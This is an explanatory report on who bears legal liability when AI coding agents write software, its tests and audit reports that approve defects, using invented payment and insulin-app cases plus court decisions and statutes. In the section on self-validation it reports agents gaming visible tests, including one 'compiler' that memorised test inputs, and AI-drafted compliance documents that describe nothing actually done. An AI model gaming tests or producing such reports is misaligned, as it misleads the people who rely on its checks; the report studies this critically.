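# Who is responsible when AI-written tests and audits approve defective work

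## How AI-written tests and audits can approve defective work

Companies rely on tests to decide when to release software. A test is a small program that runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result. People used to write both the software and its tests, but coding agents now do much of that work. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a written task, writes the program, writes and runs tests for it, fixes whatever fails and reports that the change is ready. Other AI systems comment on code before release or draft the security and compliance reports that customers ask to see. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study's finding that verification "has not kept pace" with the shift.

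When a test, review or audit report approves defective work, someone may rely on it and the defect may cause a loss. The company that released the software, the supplier of the AI tool, the auditor who vouched for the result or the professional who signed may have to pay for that loss. If none of them pays, whoever suffered the loss bears it. Who should bear it depends partly on how the check came to approve the work, because some defects would be obvious to anyone who looked and others would get past a careful expert.

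### One release, from requirement to approval

A hypothetical company sells a payment service to online shops. The shops' main requirement is that a customer who buys once pays once. A product manager turns this requirement into a specification, the written description that the coding agent will work from. Two of its lines require the service to send a payment again if the bank does not answer within ten seconds, and never to charge the customer twice for a repeat. The agent writes the service and sixty tests, repairs the code until all sixty pass, and reports the change as ready. An AI reviewer suggests clearer names for two variables. An engineer sees a column of green ticks and approves the release.

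Some weeks later a bank's computers run slow. The service requests an $80 payment and the bank takes the money, but the confirmation takes eleven seconds to arrive. By then the service has recorded the payment as failed and requested it again, so the bank takes another $80. The usual protection is to attach a unique key to each purchase, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. But the agent's code creates a new key for every attempt, so the bank treats the two requests as separate purchases. In this duplicate-payment case, hundreds of shoppers are out of pocket and the shops lose fees, staff time and some customers, but nobody is injured.

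The tests passed because they used a simulated bank, a few lines of code that the agent wrote, instead of a real one. In the timeout test, the simulated bank doesn't respond to the first attempt and takes no money, then charges the card on the second. The test finds one charge and passes. The agent had assumed that a bank that doesn't answer hasn't charged the card, and it built that assumption into both the program and the test.

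Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give the chain a compact form. Call the requirement R, the specification S, the program P, and the assumptions about the surroundings in which the program will run W. Development has gone right when two things hold:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

In words, any program that meets the specification (S) will satisfy the requirement (R) if its surroundings match the assumptions, and this program meets the specification. A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which defines the correct result. In self-validation, the agent that wrote the software also writes the tests that approve it. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its own interpretation of the specification, which Sion and April write as Ŝ, and stops when every test passes. The engineer then sees that the program and the tests agree, but neither has been checked against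 S or R.

### Three failures of self-validation

An agent can end up working to pass the tests rather than to meet the specification. Tests sample only a few of the possible inputs, so far more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the specification, and an agent that works until the tests pass stops at the first program that does. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in thirty programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature alone, but not a second set of tests that combined the same features and added no new requirement. For a database, the visible tests tried commands one at a time, while the hidden tests put several into a single query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones, and the difference grew with the size of the program.

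Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking. The name is a bit too strong, since part of the difference comes from features that work alone but fail to share data with each other, a fault that an honest, mediocre programmer's code can have too. But the name does fit some cases, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

In the duplicate-payment case, by contrast, the code and the tests shared one misreading, so they agreed and were both wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) isolated this failure in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write solutions to Python tasks and kept only wrong solutions whose faults were fairly hard to spot. Then they asked for tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. Tests written after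 the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%.

Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone, so the code seems to have outweighed the description. Instructions to reason step by step did not fix this. Under both arrangements, the tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average. Teams often report this figure, called line coverage, as a sign of thoroughness, but here it would not have revealed the problem. Even the tests from a fresh conversation missed three faults in four. Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models and deliberately picked hard faults, so their absolute rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, and the comparison between arrangements is more useful.

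Some of that remainder is omission. An agent may understand the specification perfectly, write a correct program, and still test only the behaviour it was considering as it wrote. The untested behaviour works at first, but no test shows that it does, and a later change can break it while every test still passes. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 open-source programs. The agents got a detailed specification and no code, so no faulty program could mislead them. The researchers then ran the suites against an average of 74 deliberately broken versions of each program, each built to violate a single requirement.

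The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of these faults. Yet 96% of its tests were valid, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests, so it could evidently follow the specifications. Its tests left out cases that would have exposed the faults. For example, one specification called for a command that accepts several files. The broken version ignored the second file, and one agent's test supplied only one file. Omission is also the only one of these failures that Sion and April encountered in their own experiment.

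The missing cases tend to be the ones in which something goes wrong. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves a record and returns "ok" whether or not the save worked. A test that only looks for "ok" will pass even when the save fails. Parris ran a rule-based scanner for such patterns on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. Parris built the scanner, and its findings are suspicious patterns that may not be defects. Two of its fifteen checks look for faults like those in the duplicate-payment case. One flags tests that cover normal operation but neglect failures, and the other flags repeated writes without protection against duplicates.

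In February 2026, a missing test let Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, value one token at about $1.12 when its market price was roughly $2,200. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a change that a contributor submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Many borrowers lost most or all of the collateral they had put up in that token, and the platform was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, went through all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed human review and a governance vote with 99.1% in favour. Rekt lists among Claude's contributions a check that the price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Protos quotes a critic, Mikko Ohtamaa, who pointed out that ordinary automated tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that nobody had included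 one to check that the price was reasonable.

### What testing can and cannot close

A better test would have protected Moonwell's borrowers, but no amount of testing would catch some other defects. Sion and April sort these defects using four gaps that together make up the difference between what people need and what the software does in live use.

| Gap | Lies between | How it could produce a double charge | What can close it |
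|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the written specification | The specification never forbids a second charge | People who approve, before any code exists, what a release must demonstrate |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The specification forbids it and the code does it anyway | Testing and other verification against the specification |
| Evaluation | The tests the agent can see and the specification | The code passes every visible test and charges twice in a situation they leave out | Tests kept hidden from the agent that builds the software |
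| Model | The assumed surroundings and the real ones | Everyone assumes that a silent bank has taken no money | Evidence from live operation, which corrects the assumption |

Testing against the specification closes only the conformance gap. To close the evaluation gap, a company must also keep some tests away from the builder, which depends on how it organises the work. More testing doesn't help with the requirement gap or the model gap, because the standard the tests check against is itself wrong. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) makes a similar point about small programming tasks: a human still has to write a correct specification, and a passing test suite is easy to mistake for proof. Sion and April want the final report to state these limits. Their illustrative example blocks a release because a payment retried after a timeout left two transactions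 on record, and it lists simultaneous retries on several servers as not verified.

A real defect can fit more than one row of the table. In the duplicate-payment case, the code broke a rule in the specification, which is a failure of conformance. But the stand-in bank was also based on a false belief about how banks behave. A tester who knew that a bank can take the money and then fail to respond would have needed only one more test to expose the defect. If the product manager had left the rule out, the program would have met its specification, every test that accurately checked the specification would have passed, and the mistake would belong to whoever wrote the specification. The shopper would have been charged twice in either case, but a court deciding who was careless would reach a different answer.

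### The dosing-app case

In the other running case, also invented, a company sells an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject. A coding agent wrote the app and its tests, and all the tests pass. A user who wants half a unit types ".5". The app drops the decimal point and shows 5. The user does not notice, injects ten times the intended dose, collapses from low blood sugar and ends up in hospital. The agent had tested half a unit many times, but always written as "0.5".

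The company is fictional, but the defect has a precedent. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, an insulin-pump app distributed in 2023 recorded ".2" as 2 units and could record ".20" as 20, so a user could receive 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths. The app did show the wrong number on a confirmation screen before delivering the insulin, which a defendant's lawyer would cite early in a case. The maker's iPhone app later had a different fault in how it handled digits. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) says that a digit was doubled if the user held down the entry field to magnify it while typing, and attributes the fault to software design.

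Neither notice mentions AI, and faulty dose calculators existed before coding agents. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) found that 91% of the apps it assessed did not check the quality of what the user typed, and 67% risked recommending an inappropriate dose, according to the commentary *‘Trust but verify’*. So the agent in the dosing-app case made a mistake that human programmers had been making for years, and that a company in this trade could have known about.

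### When the report is AI-written too

AI can also write the reviews and audits that are meant to add a check beyond the tests. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires companies that sell software there to produce technical documentation, which may include a risk assessment and test reports. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, warns that a coding agent can generate all of it. The resulting documents contain what their readers expect but may not match anything the company has done. She calls this "vibe compliance". She accepts that an AI draft can help a small firm with little security expertise, if somebody scrutinises it and carries out the measures it recommends.

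Audits can fail in the same ways as self-validation. If a report passes because it has a fixed list of headings, an agent can fill in the headings. If the auditor, human or AI, works from the builder's own account of the software, the audit inherits the builder's misreading. For example, an auditor of the payment service who reads "retries tested, no duplicate charges" learns only what the stand-in bank did. An audit based on a checklist of known risks can also miss risks that aren't on the list. Sion and April similarly argue that a separate testing agent helps less if it has read the builder's code, tests or reasoning. An audit report can be produced without any independent verification, which here means checking by a person or agent that does not share the builder's context, management or incentives.

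### The parties

Six kinds of party appear in both cases. The tool maker is the company that supplies the AI for coding, testing or auditing. The term includes the developer of the underlying model when they are the same company. A certifier is an outside auditor, assessor or testing body whose report others rely on.

| Party | Duplicate-payment case | Dosing-app case |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing company | The firm that sells the payment service | The firm that sells the app |
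| Tool maker | The supplier of the coding agent | The supplier of the coding agent |
| Reviewer | The engineer who approved the release | The professional who signed off the app |
| Certifier | An auditor who gave the service a clean report | A testing body that passed the app |
| Relying party | A shop that chose the service because of the report | A user who chose the app because it had passed |
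| Injured third party | A shopper whose card the bank charged twice | The same user, in relation to the tool maker and the testing body |

The last two rows overlap because a person can be a third party to one company and not to another. The app's user has a contract with the releasing company, even if it is only the terms on the download screen, but has none with the tool maker or the testing body. The shoppers in the duplicate-payment case dealt with the shops and have probably never heard of the payment service.

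### Liability, accountability and blame

Liability is a legal obligation to remedy a harm. In the United States, its main source apart from contract is tort law, the rules on wrongful injury, which come mostly from state courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains the two forms that matter most here.

Negligence is liability for foreseeable harm that results from a failure to take the reasonable care owed to the injured party. The claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and causation. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough for the law to count. The standard of care is the level of care that a court expects of someone in the defendant's position. A driver owes other road users reasonable care, while a doctor has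 to meet the standard that prevails in the medical profession. Software teams that use agents have no such settled practice to point to. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and Santos, 2026) analysed a panel discussion among researchers and industry experts and found that it was still an open question how much human review is enough.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In products liability, for example, a commercial seller of a defective product pays for the injury that the defect causes, however careful the seller was. One rationale is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

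The difference matters a good deal in both cases. The app's user was physically injured and, if the app counts as a product, does not have to show that anyone tested it badly. The shops lost only money, and courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. The engineer who approved the payment service may well have been careless, but an employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so the shops' lawyers would bring the claim against the company.

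Inside the company, the engineer still has to explain the approval to a manager and may lose a promotion over it. This is accountability, an obligation to answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask, and it can exist even where no court would award damages. Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. In the dosing app case, the company may owe damages under strict liability even if everyone there took reasonable care. A manager who cut the testing budget may deserve blame but owe nothing if no harm resulted.

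Computers made it hard to assign responsibility well before agents could write tests. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: so many people contribute to a system that no one seems to have caused the outcome; developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs; people blame the computer; and companies own software without being liable for it. In the duplicate-payment case, saying "the agent wrote the test" is a way of blaming the computer, but it is also accurate. Feng and colleagues hold that people remain responsible for software that AI has generated and tested, but that accountability becomes harder to locate when they have inspected only part of it. The engineer who approved the payment service, for example, had inspected only a list of passed tests.

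## The case for holding the company that releases the software responsible

On this view, a company that releases defective software should pay for the harm the software causes, whatever checked it beforehand. If an AI agent wrote the tests, the company is still responsible because it chose to use the agent. It also decided that the software was ready, and could have waited for a better check. Most people who hold this view think existing law already makes the company responsible, or nearly does.

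In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is liable for inaccuracies in the summaries its human writers produce, and it has to honour the contracts its human representatives sign. If it could escape these obligations by giving the same work to software, it would have a new reason to replace its staff, because the software would be cheaper and would also free it from liability for mistakes. Schneier calls this "a massive handout to companies".

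The same argument applies to testing. If a human tester at the payment company had carelessly written the simulated bank that never takes money before it stops responding, the company would be responsible for the tester's carelessness. It would be strange if the shops had a weaker claim because the company gave the job to a coding agent, but under English law they may well have one.

### The UK statement on AI harms

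The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, judges and academics supported by the Ministry of Justice, promotes the use of English law for new technology. On 7 July 2026 it published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by six barristers (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) that covers unintended harm. The statement does not bind judges, but Fountain Court Chambers notes that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency. The drafters knew of no English court that had yet applied negligence to an AI failure, according to the Law Gazette, so their statement is an informed prediction.

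The argument starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality, which means it cannot have rights or duties or be sued. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, any liability therefore has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it.

It follows that nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself. Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another person committed. An AI system is not a person and cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so there is nothing for the employer to answer for. But employees can still commit wrongs while they use AI. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, writes that the employer is then liable in the usual way. (Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters.)

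The shops' claim is weaker when the tester is a coding agent, because they can't rely on proving that the tester was careless, as they could with a human. They have to find carelessness in a person or in the company's own arrangements. They might point to the engineer who approved the release, or to a manager who let the agent write its own tests. Lavy told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI". That is true, but deciding to deploy AI is not careless in itself. A company with a sensible process could escape liability for its agent's mistake when it would have had to pay for the same mistake by an employee. Schneier's proposal would close this gap, and to that extent it goes further than current English law.

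The law already closes part of the liability gap through non-delegable duties, which leave the person who owes them liable even after giving the work to someone else. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe one to their staff. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a fault in the tool injured a patient, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A company that sells a dosing app to the public is not usually considered to owe such a duty, but a hospital that gave its patients the same app as part of their treatment might be.

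Where neither a contract nor a special duty applies, ordinary negligence law determines who is liable. Whittaker reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not, at least for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, because such a model has so many possible uses that it is hard to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one. In both running cases, the releasing company is a user of AI, because it used a coding agent, and also the developer of a narrow application. The company that released the insulin calculator would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen how the calculator would be used.

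### Air Canada and Google

Two decisions concern companies that tried to disown what their software told people. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to request the discount before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

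In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both of Air Canada's arguments. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone justifiably relied. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains that the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with its customer. The tribunal found that Air Canada breached this duty because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's second argument because a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another, according to a summary in Business Law Today.

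Commentators have given a lot of weight to a decision on a small claim. The tribunal that made it is not a court, and McMillan points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

The decision matters for a test report only if somebody outside the company relied on the report. In the duplicate-payment case, the shops never saw the test results, so the company made no statement to them. If the company had written "retries tested, no duplicate charges" on its website and a shop had signed up because of it, the shop would be in much the same position as Moffatt. The shoppers would not be in that position, because they neither read the statement nor relied on it.

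Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the UK drafters take a similar view of chatbots. They think a court would probably attribute a website chatbot's statements to the business. The court would then look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, rather than in its output. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no belief about whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. So the payment company could weaken a claim by labelling its report "written by AI, reviewed by nobody", but it would then sell fewer subscriptions.

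The second decision concerns Google. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that linked the publisher to fraud and subscription traps. The publisher said Google's AI had mixed it up with unrelated companies. Google answered that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. German courts had long applied that rule to ordinary search results.

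On 28 May 2026, the Munich court held that the summary was Google's own content and ordered Google to stop making most of the claims at issue (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the summary, unlike a list of links to what others have written, combined sources into assertions that none of them contained. The court also rejected the defence that users could click through to the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to the broadcaster DW, the judges called the summary "a self-contained statement" and found that nothing in it warned readers that it might be unreliable.

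That defence would be even weaker for a test report, because a shop that reads "all tests passed" usually has no access to the tests, while a Google user can open the cited pages. A company that publishes an AI-drafted audit summary under its own name would also struggle to argue that the summary is someone else's content.

The ruling offers little guidance on what care a company must take, however, because the publisher sought an order to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault, and the court awarded no damages. The injunction is also only interim, and Google said it would appeal. Days later, a Berlin court hearing a trademark and unfair-competition case declined to attribute AI summaries to the search operator, partly because users understand that the content comes from third-party sites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). Germany's Federal Court of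 Justice may settle the question of attribution in a separate appeal from Hamm.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has legislated against the argument that Air Canada tried. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under it, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

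The section does less than its supporters' language might suggest. The Senate committee's analysis found no defendant who had ever succeeded with this defence, and stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three.

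In a California court, the payment company could not defend itself merely by arguing that the agent wrote a bad test on its own initiative. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the problem, or that the agent's supplier was at fault. The supplier could not blame the AI's autonomy either, because it developed the AI. AB 316 therefore limits the dispute to people and companies, but it doesn't settle which of them is responsible.

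### Sixty passing tests as evidence of care

A company that can't blame the agent will point to the tests, all sixty of which passed before release. Isn't that reasonable care?

The sixty passing tests are some evidence of care, and a company that had run no tests would be worse off. But the agent worked until every test passed, so the engineer would have seen sixty green ticks whether the program was right or wrong. The ticks show that the company had a testing step, but not that anyone with an independent view of the requirement had looked for the defect.

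An English court would therefore examine how the company reached the result. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a summary of the UK statement for injury lawyers, the court would often have to consider which AI the company deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task at all. Industry guidance and expert witnesses would help set the standard.

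The company's next argument is likely to be that everyone works this way. That may be close to the truth, going by the study that Cawley reports. American courts have had an answer to this since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision of a federal appeals court. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal up the East Coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither heard the forecasts that would have sent it to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable all the same. Common practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, he wrote, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, and the courts have the last word on what care requires. (Hand later expressed the idea as a formula that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss.)

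English law gives professional practice more weight, but that practice must still withstand logical analysis, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes of clinical cases. Relying on the agent that wrote the code to approve it would be hard to defend by that standard.

The equivalent of the radio here might be a second set of tests that an agent writes in a fresh conversation from the specification alone, as in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. Ordering these tests takes little effort, so a claimant's lawyer would ask why the company had not done it. The company might fairly answer that the missing test looks obvious only in hindsight, and that human testers overlook cases too. A company that had kept its tests separate, asked someone who understands banks to read them, and still missed the defect would have much better evidence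 of care than sixty ticks. That company might win its case, as it should under a negligence rule.

### Whether the false pass caused the harm

A careless company is liable for negligence only if its carelessness caused the harm. A defence lawyer could argue that a false pass did not cause the harm, because the defect was in the program before the test ran and the test only failed to find it.

The same reasoning applies in *The T.J. Hooper*. The court concluded that the masters would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts, which was enough to establish causation even though the missing radios did not cause the storm. Under the usual test, known as "but for" causation, a breach is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, regardless of which event came first. The releasing company is also in a worse position than a bystander who failed to notice a danger,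 because it put the software into use itself. Its breach is releasing the payment service without an adequate check, and without that release nobody would have paid twice.

The claimant still has to show that a careful check would have exposed the defect, that the company would then have fixed it or held the release, and that this would have prevented the loss. In civil cases, each of these has to be more likely than not. The first is often the hardest to show.

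Tests written from the specification alone caught 25% of the faults for Konstantinou and colleagues. If a shop's only complaint is that the company failed to order such tests, and the same figure holds for this defect, the shop loses. The company was careless, but the tests would have missed the defect three times out of four. To win, the shop has to argue that reasonable care required something stronger, such as a tester who understood banks.

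An average over many faults is weak evidence about one fault, but software allows a kind of proof that storms don't. The UK drafters expect experts to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment, including simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. In the duplicate-payment case, an expert could run the old program against a simulated bank that charges the card but sends no reply, and the second charge would appear at once. This would prove only that the right test would have caught the defect, and the company will reply that a reasonable tester would not have thought of that test. The expert could then give the original specification to the same agent in a hundred fresh conversations and count how many of the resulting test suites catch the defect. The expert would need the specification, the old code and access to the same version of the model, and some of these may be gone.

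English courts can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically when the defendant's own breach created the gap in the records. Mandagere gives the example of a developer that should have recorded certain inputs and did not. The same could apply to a releasing company that deletes its agent's logs.

Defendants may also blame each other. Suppose the engineer and an outside auditor both carelessly approved the payment service. The engineer can't avoid responsibility by saying that the auditor missed the defect too, because the release would have stopped if either of them had caught it. Each one's carelessness is therefore a "but for" cause of the loss.

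The "but for" test fails in a rarer arrangement. Suppose a release needs two approvals out of three, and three separate firms all approve carelessly. Each firm can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead on the other two votes, so none of them is liable under the test. English law can address this through a doctrine called material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it applies where several parties in breach of duty contributed to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. Proof that a party's actions materially contributed can then be enough, and the UK drafters saw no reason in principle to exclude harms involving AI. The problem hardly arises if all three reviewers work for the releasing company, because the company answers for all of them.

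A claimant might also cite *Fairchild*, a 2002 decision about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Nobody could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the court accepted proof that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The UK drafters suggest that the opacity of AI might lead a court to reason similarly. This argument seems unlikely to succeed for a failed software check, because experts can usually rerun the program. A&O Shearman also notes that courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, which rules out the shops' claims for now.

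Finally, the company might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the harm. The drafters compare an autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain, and the adult who should have been supervising can remain liable.

### Whether the company could have known

The company's most serious defence is that negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody would have guessed. The UK drafters accept that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the system would fail. They also think it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability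 for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

A lot depends on how broadly a court reads "of the kind". Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular failure. The payment company would say it could not have known that its agent would build one mistaken assumption into a simulated bank. The shops would say anyone in the trade could foresee that resending a payment might cause a double charge.

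The shops have the stronger argument here, because the company's own specification required the retry and prohibited the double charge, so the company can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. The dosing-app company did not write its risk down, but the Omnipod 5 recall had already made the same kind of fault public. It was also foreseeable that the check would fail, because by 2026 several research groups had published evidence that agents' tests miss faults in the same agents' code. A company that did not know about these risks would often have failed to look for them, and negligence covers risks that a reasonable company would have discovered.

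The defence succeeds in some cases. Suppose the bank had always reported failed payments correctly, then changed its system without notice a month after the release. Even a tester with the best information available would not have caught the resulting double charges. The company was not careless, so under negligence law the shops and shoppers would bear the loss unless a contract assigned it to someone else.

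### The two cases compared

The user of the dosing app has a strong negligence claim. The company sold the app to people who would inject the insulin dose it showed, so physical harm from a wrong number was plainly foreseeable. One test with ".5" would have exposed the defect, and the user's lawyers can reasonably cite the Omnipod 5 recall to argue that a careful tester would have included one.

The company would reply that the user saw a 5 on the screen and injected it anyway. English law treats this as contributory negligence, which can reduce damages but never eliminate them. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK drafters give the example of a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge, though they mainly have commercial users in mind. A court might reduce the damages awarded to a patient who missed a tenfold error, but it is hard to guess by how much.

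In England, a patient injured by a phone app would probably recover nothing from a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, unless a contract term entitled them to compensation. Strict liability for defective products there mostly covers physical goods, and an app is pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit. Until it changes, the company that releases an app is generally liable only if it was careless.

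The payment company may have been just as careless, but the shops and shoppers are much less likely to win a negligence claim because they lost only money. Under the economic-loss rule, courts usually leave such losses to contract law, so the judge might never consider the simulated bank or the sixty ticks. The shops would do better to start with the terms they agreed to when they signed up, but the shoppers never agreed to any terms with the payment company.

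## The case for leaving responsibility to contracts and insurance

A shop accepted the payment company's terms before it took its first payment through the service, and the payment company accepted a supplier's terms before its engineers ran the coding agent. Supporters of private allocation think these agreements, together with the insurance each business buys, should determine who bears the loss from a double charge. A court would enforce what the parties agreed, and nobody would have to prove what a careful tester would have thought to check.

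The main argument is that customers usually know far more than the supplier about how much a defect would cost them. The expected cost of a defect is its probability multiplied by that loss. A florist might spend an afternoon apologizing to customers after a fault in the payment service, while a ticket seller that takes ten thousand payments in an hour could lose a large part of its business. If the law made the payment company liable for every loss, it would probably charge both of them for the average risk, and the florist would in effect pay for the ticket seller's cover. If the terms limit liability, the florist gets a cheaper service, and the ticket seller can negotiate a higher limit, keep a second payment provider ready or buy insurance.

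Courts reasoned this way long before software. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The mill stood idle, but its owners could not recover their lost profits because, in the judges' view, the carrier did not know that the mill would stop without the shaft. The rule gives customers who risk unusual losses a reason to say so before agreeing a price.

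Software suppliers have a further reason to want a limit on liability, because one defect can reach every customer on the same day. One bad release could put a small supplier with unlimited liability out of business, and an insurer would struggle to quote for that risk.

Contracts can also give customers more than negligence law does. The payment company could promise to refund duplicate charges and pay each shop's costs within five days, whatever the cause. A shop then wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The shop could also insist that someone other than the building agent write the tests, and ask to see the results.

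The argument is weaker on the probability of a double charge. A shop can estimate what one would cost it, but it can't see that one agent wrote both the service and the tests, or that the simulated bank never took a payment and then failed to respond. The payment company could find out both. A shop that accepts a liability cap without knowing these things has accepted a risk it could only partly estimate.

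### Warranties, disclaimers and caps

Under American law, a software supplier's default obligations depend first on whether the software is a good or a service. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Under it, a merchant gives an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A second warranty arises if the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller to choose something suitable. A supplier of services normally promises only to take reasonable care.

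Courts have usually treated packaged software as a good. They are less consistent about custom development and software that customers use over the internet. They often ask whether the contract is mainly for goods or services. The payment service runs on the company's own computers, so a court might well call it a service. The dosing app is closer to a packaged product because the user downloads it.

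The classification often makes little practical difference, because a seller can disclaim both warranties. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, which is why software terms contain paragraphs in capital letters. Selling something "as is" usually disclaims the warranties too. Two other clauses limit what the customer can recover if the seller breaks a promise. A cap sets a maximum, often the fees for the past year. An exclusion of consequential loss rules out knock-on losses, such as lost profits from customers who leave.

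Suppose a shop pays the company $3,000 a year and loses $20,000 because of the double charges: $2,000 in bank fees and staff time and $18,000 in lost business. The exclusion probably prevents the shop from recovering the $18,000. The other $2,000 is below the cap, so the shop can recover it, but only if the company broke a promise. If the company supplies the service "as is", it may not have made one.

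American courts enforce such clauses between businesses even when the seller knew about the defect. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used Timberline's bidding software to price work on a Seattle hospital, and the bid came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held that the licence limited what Mortenson could recover to the price of the software.

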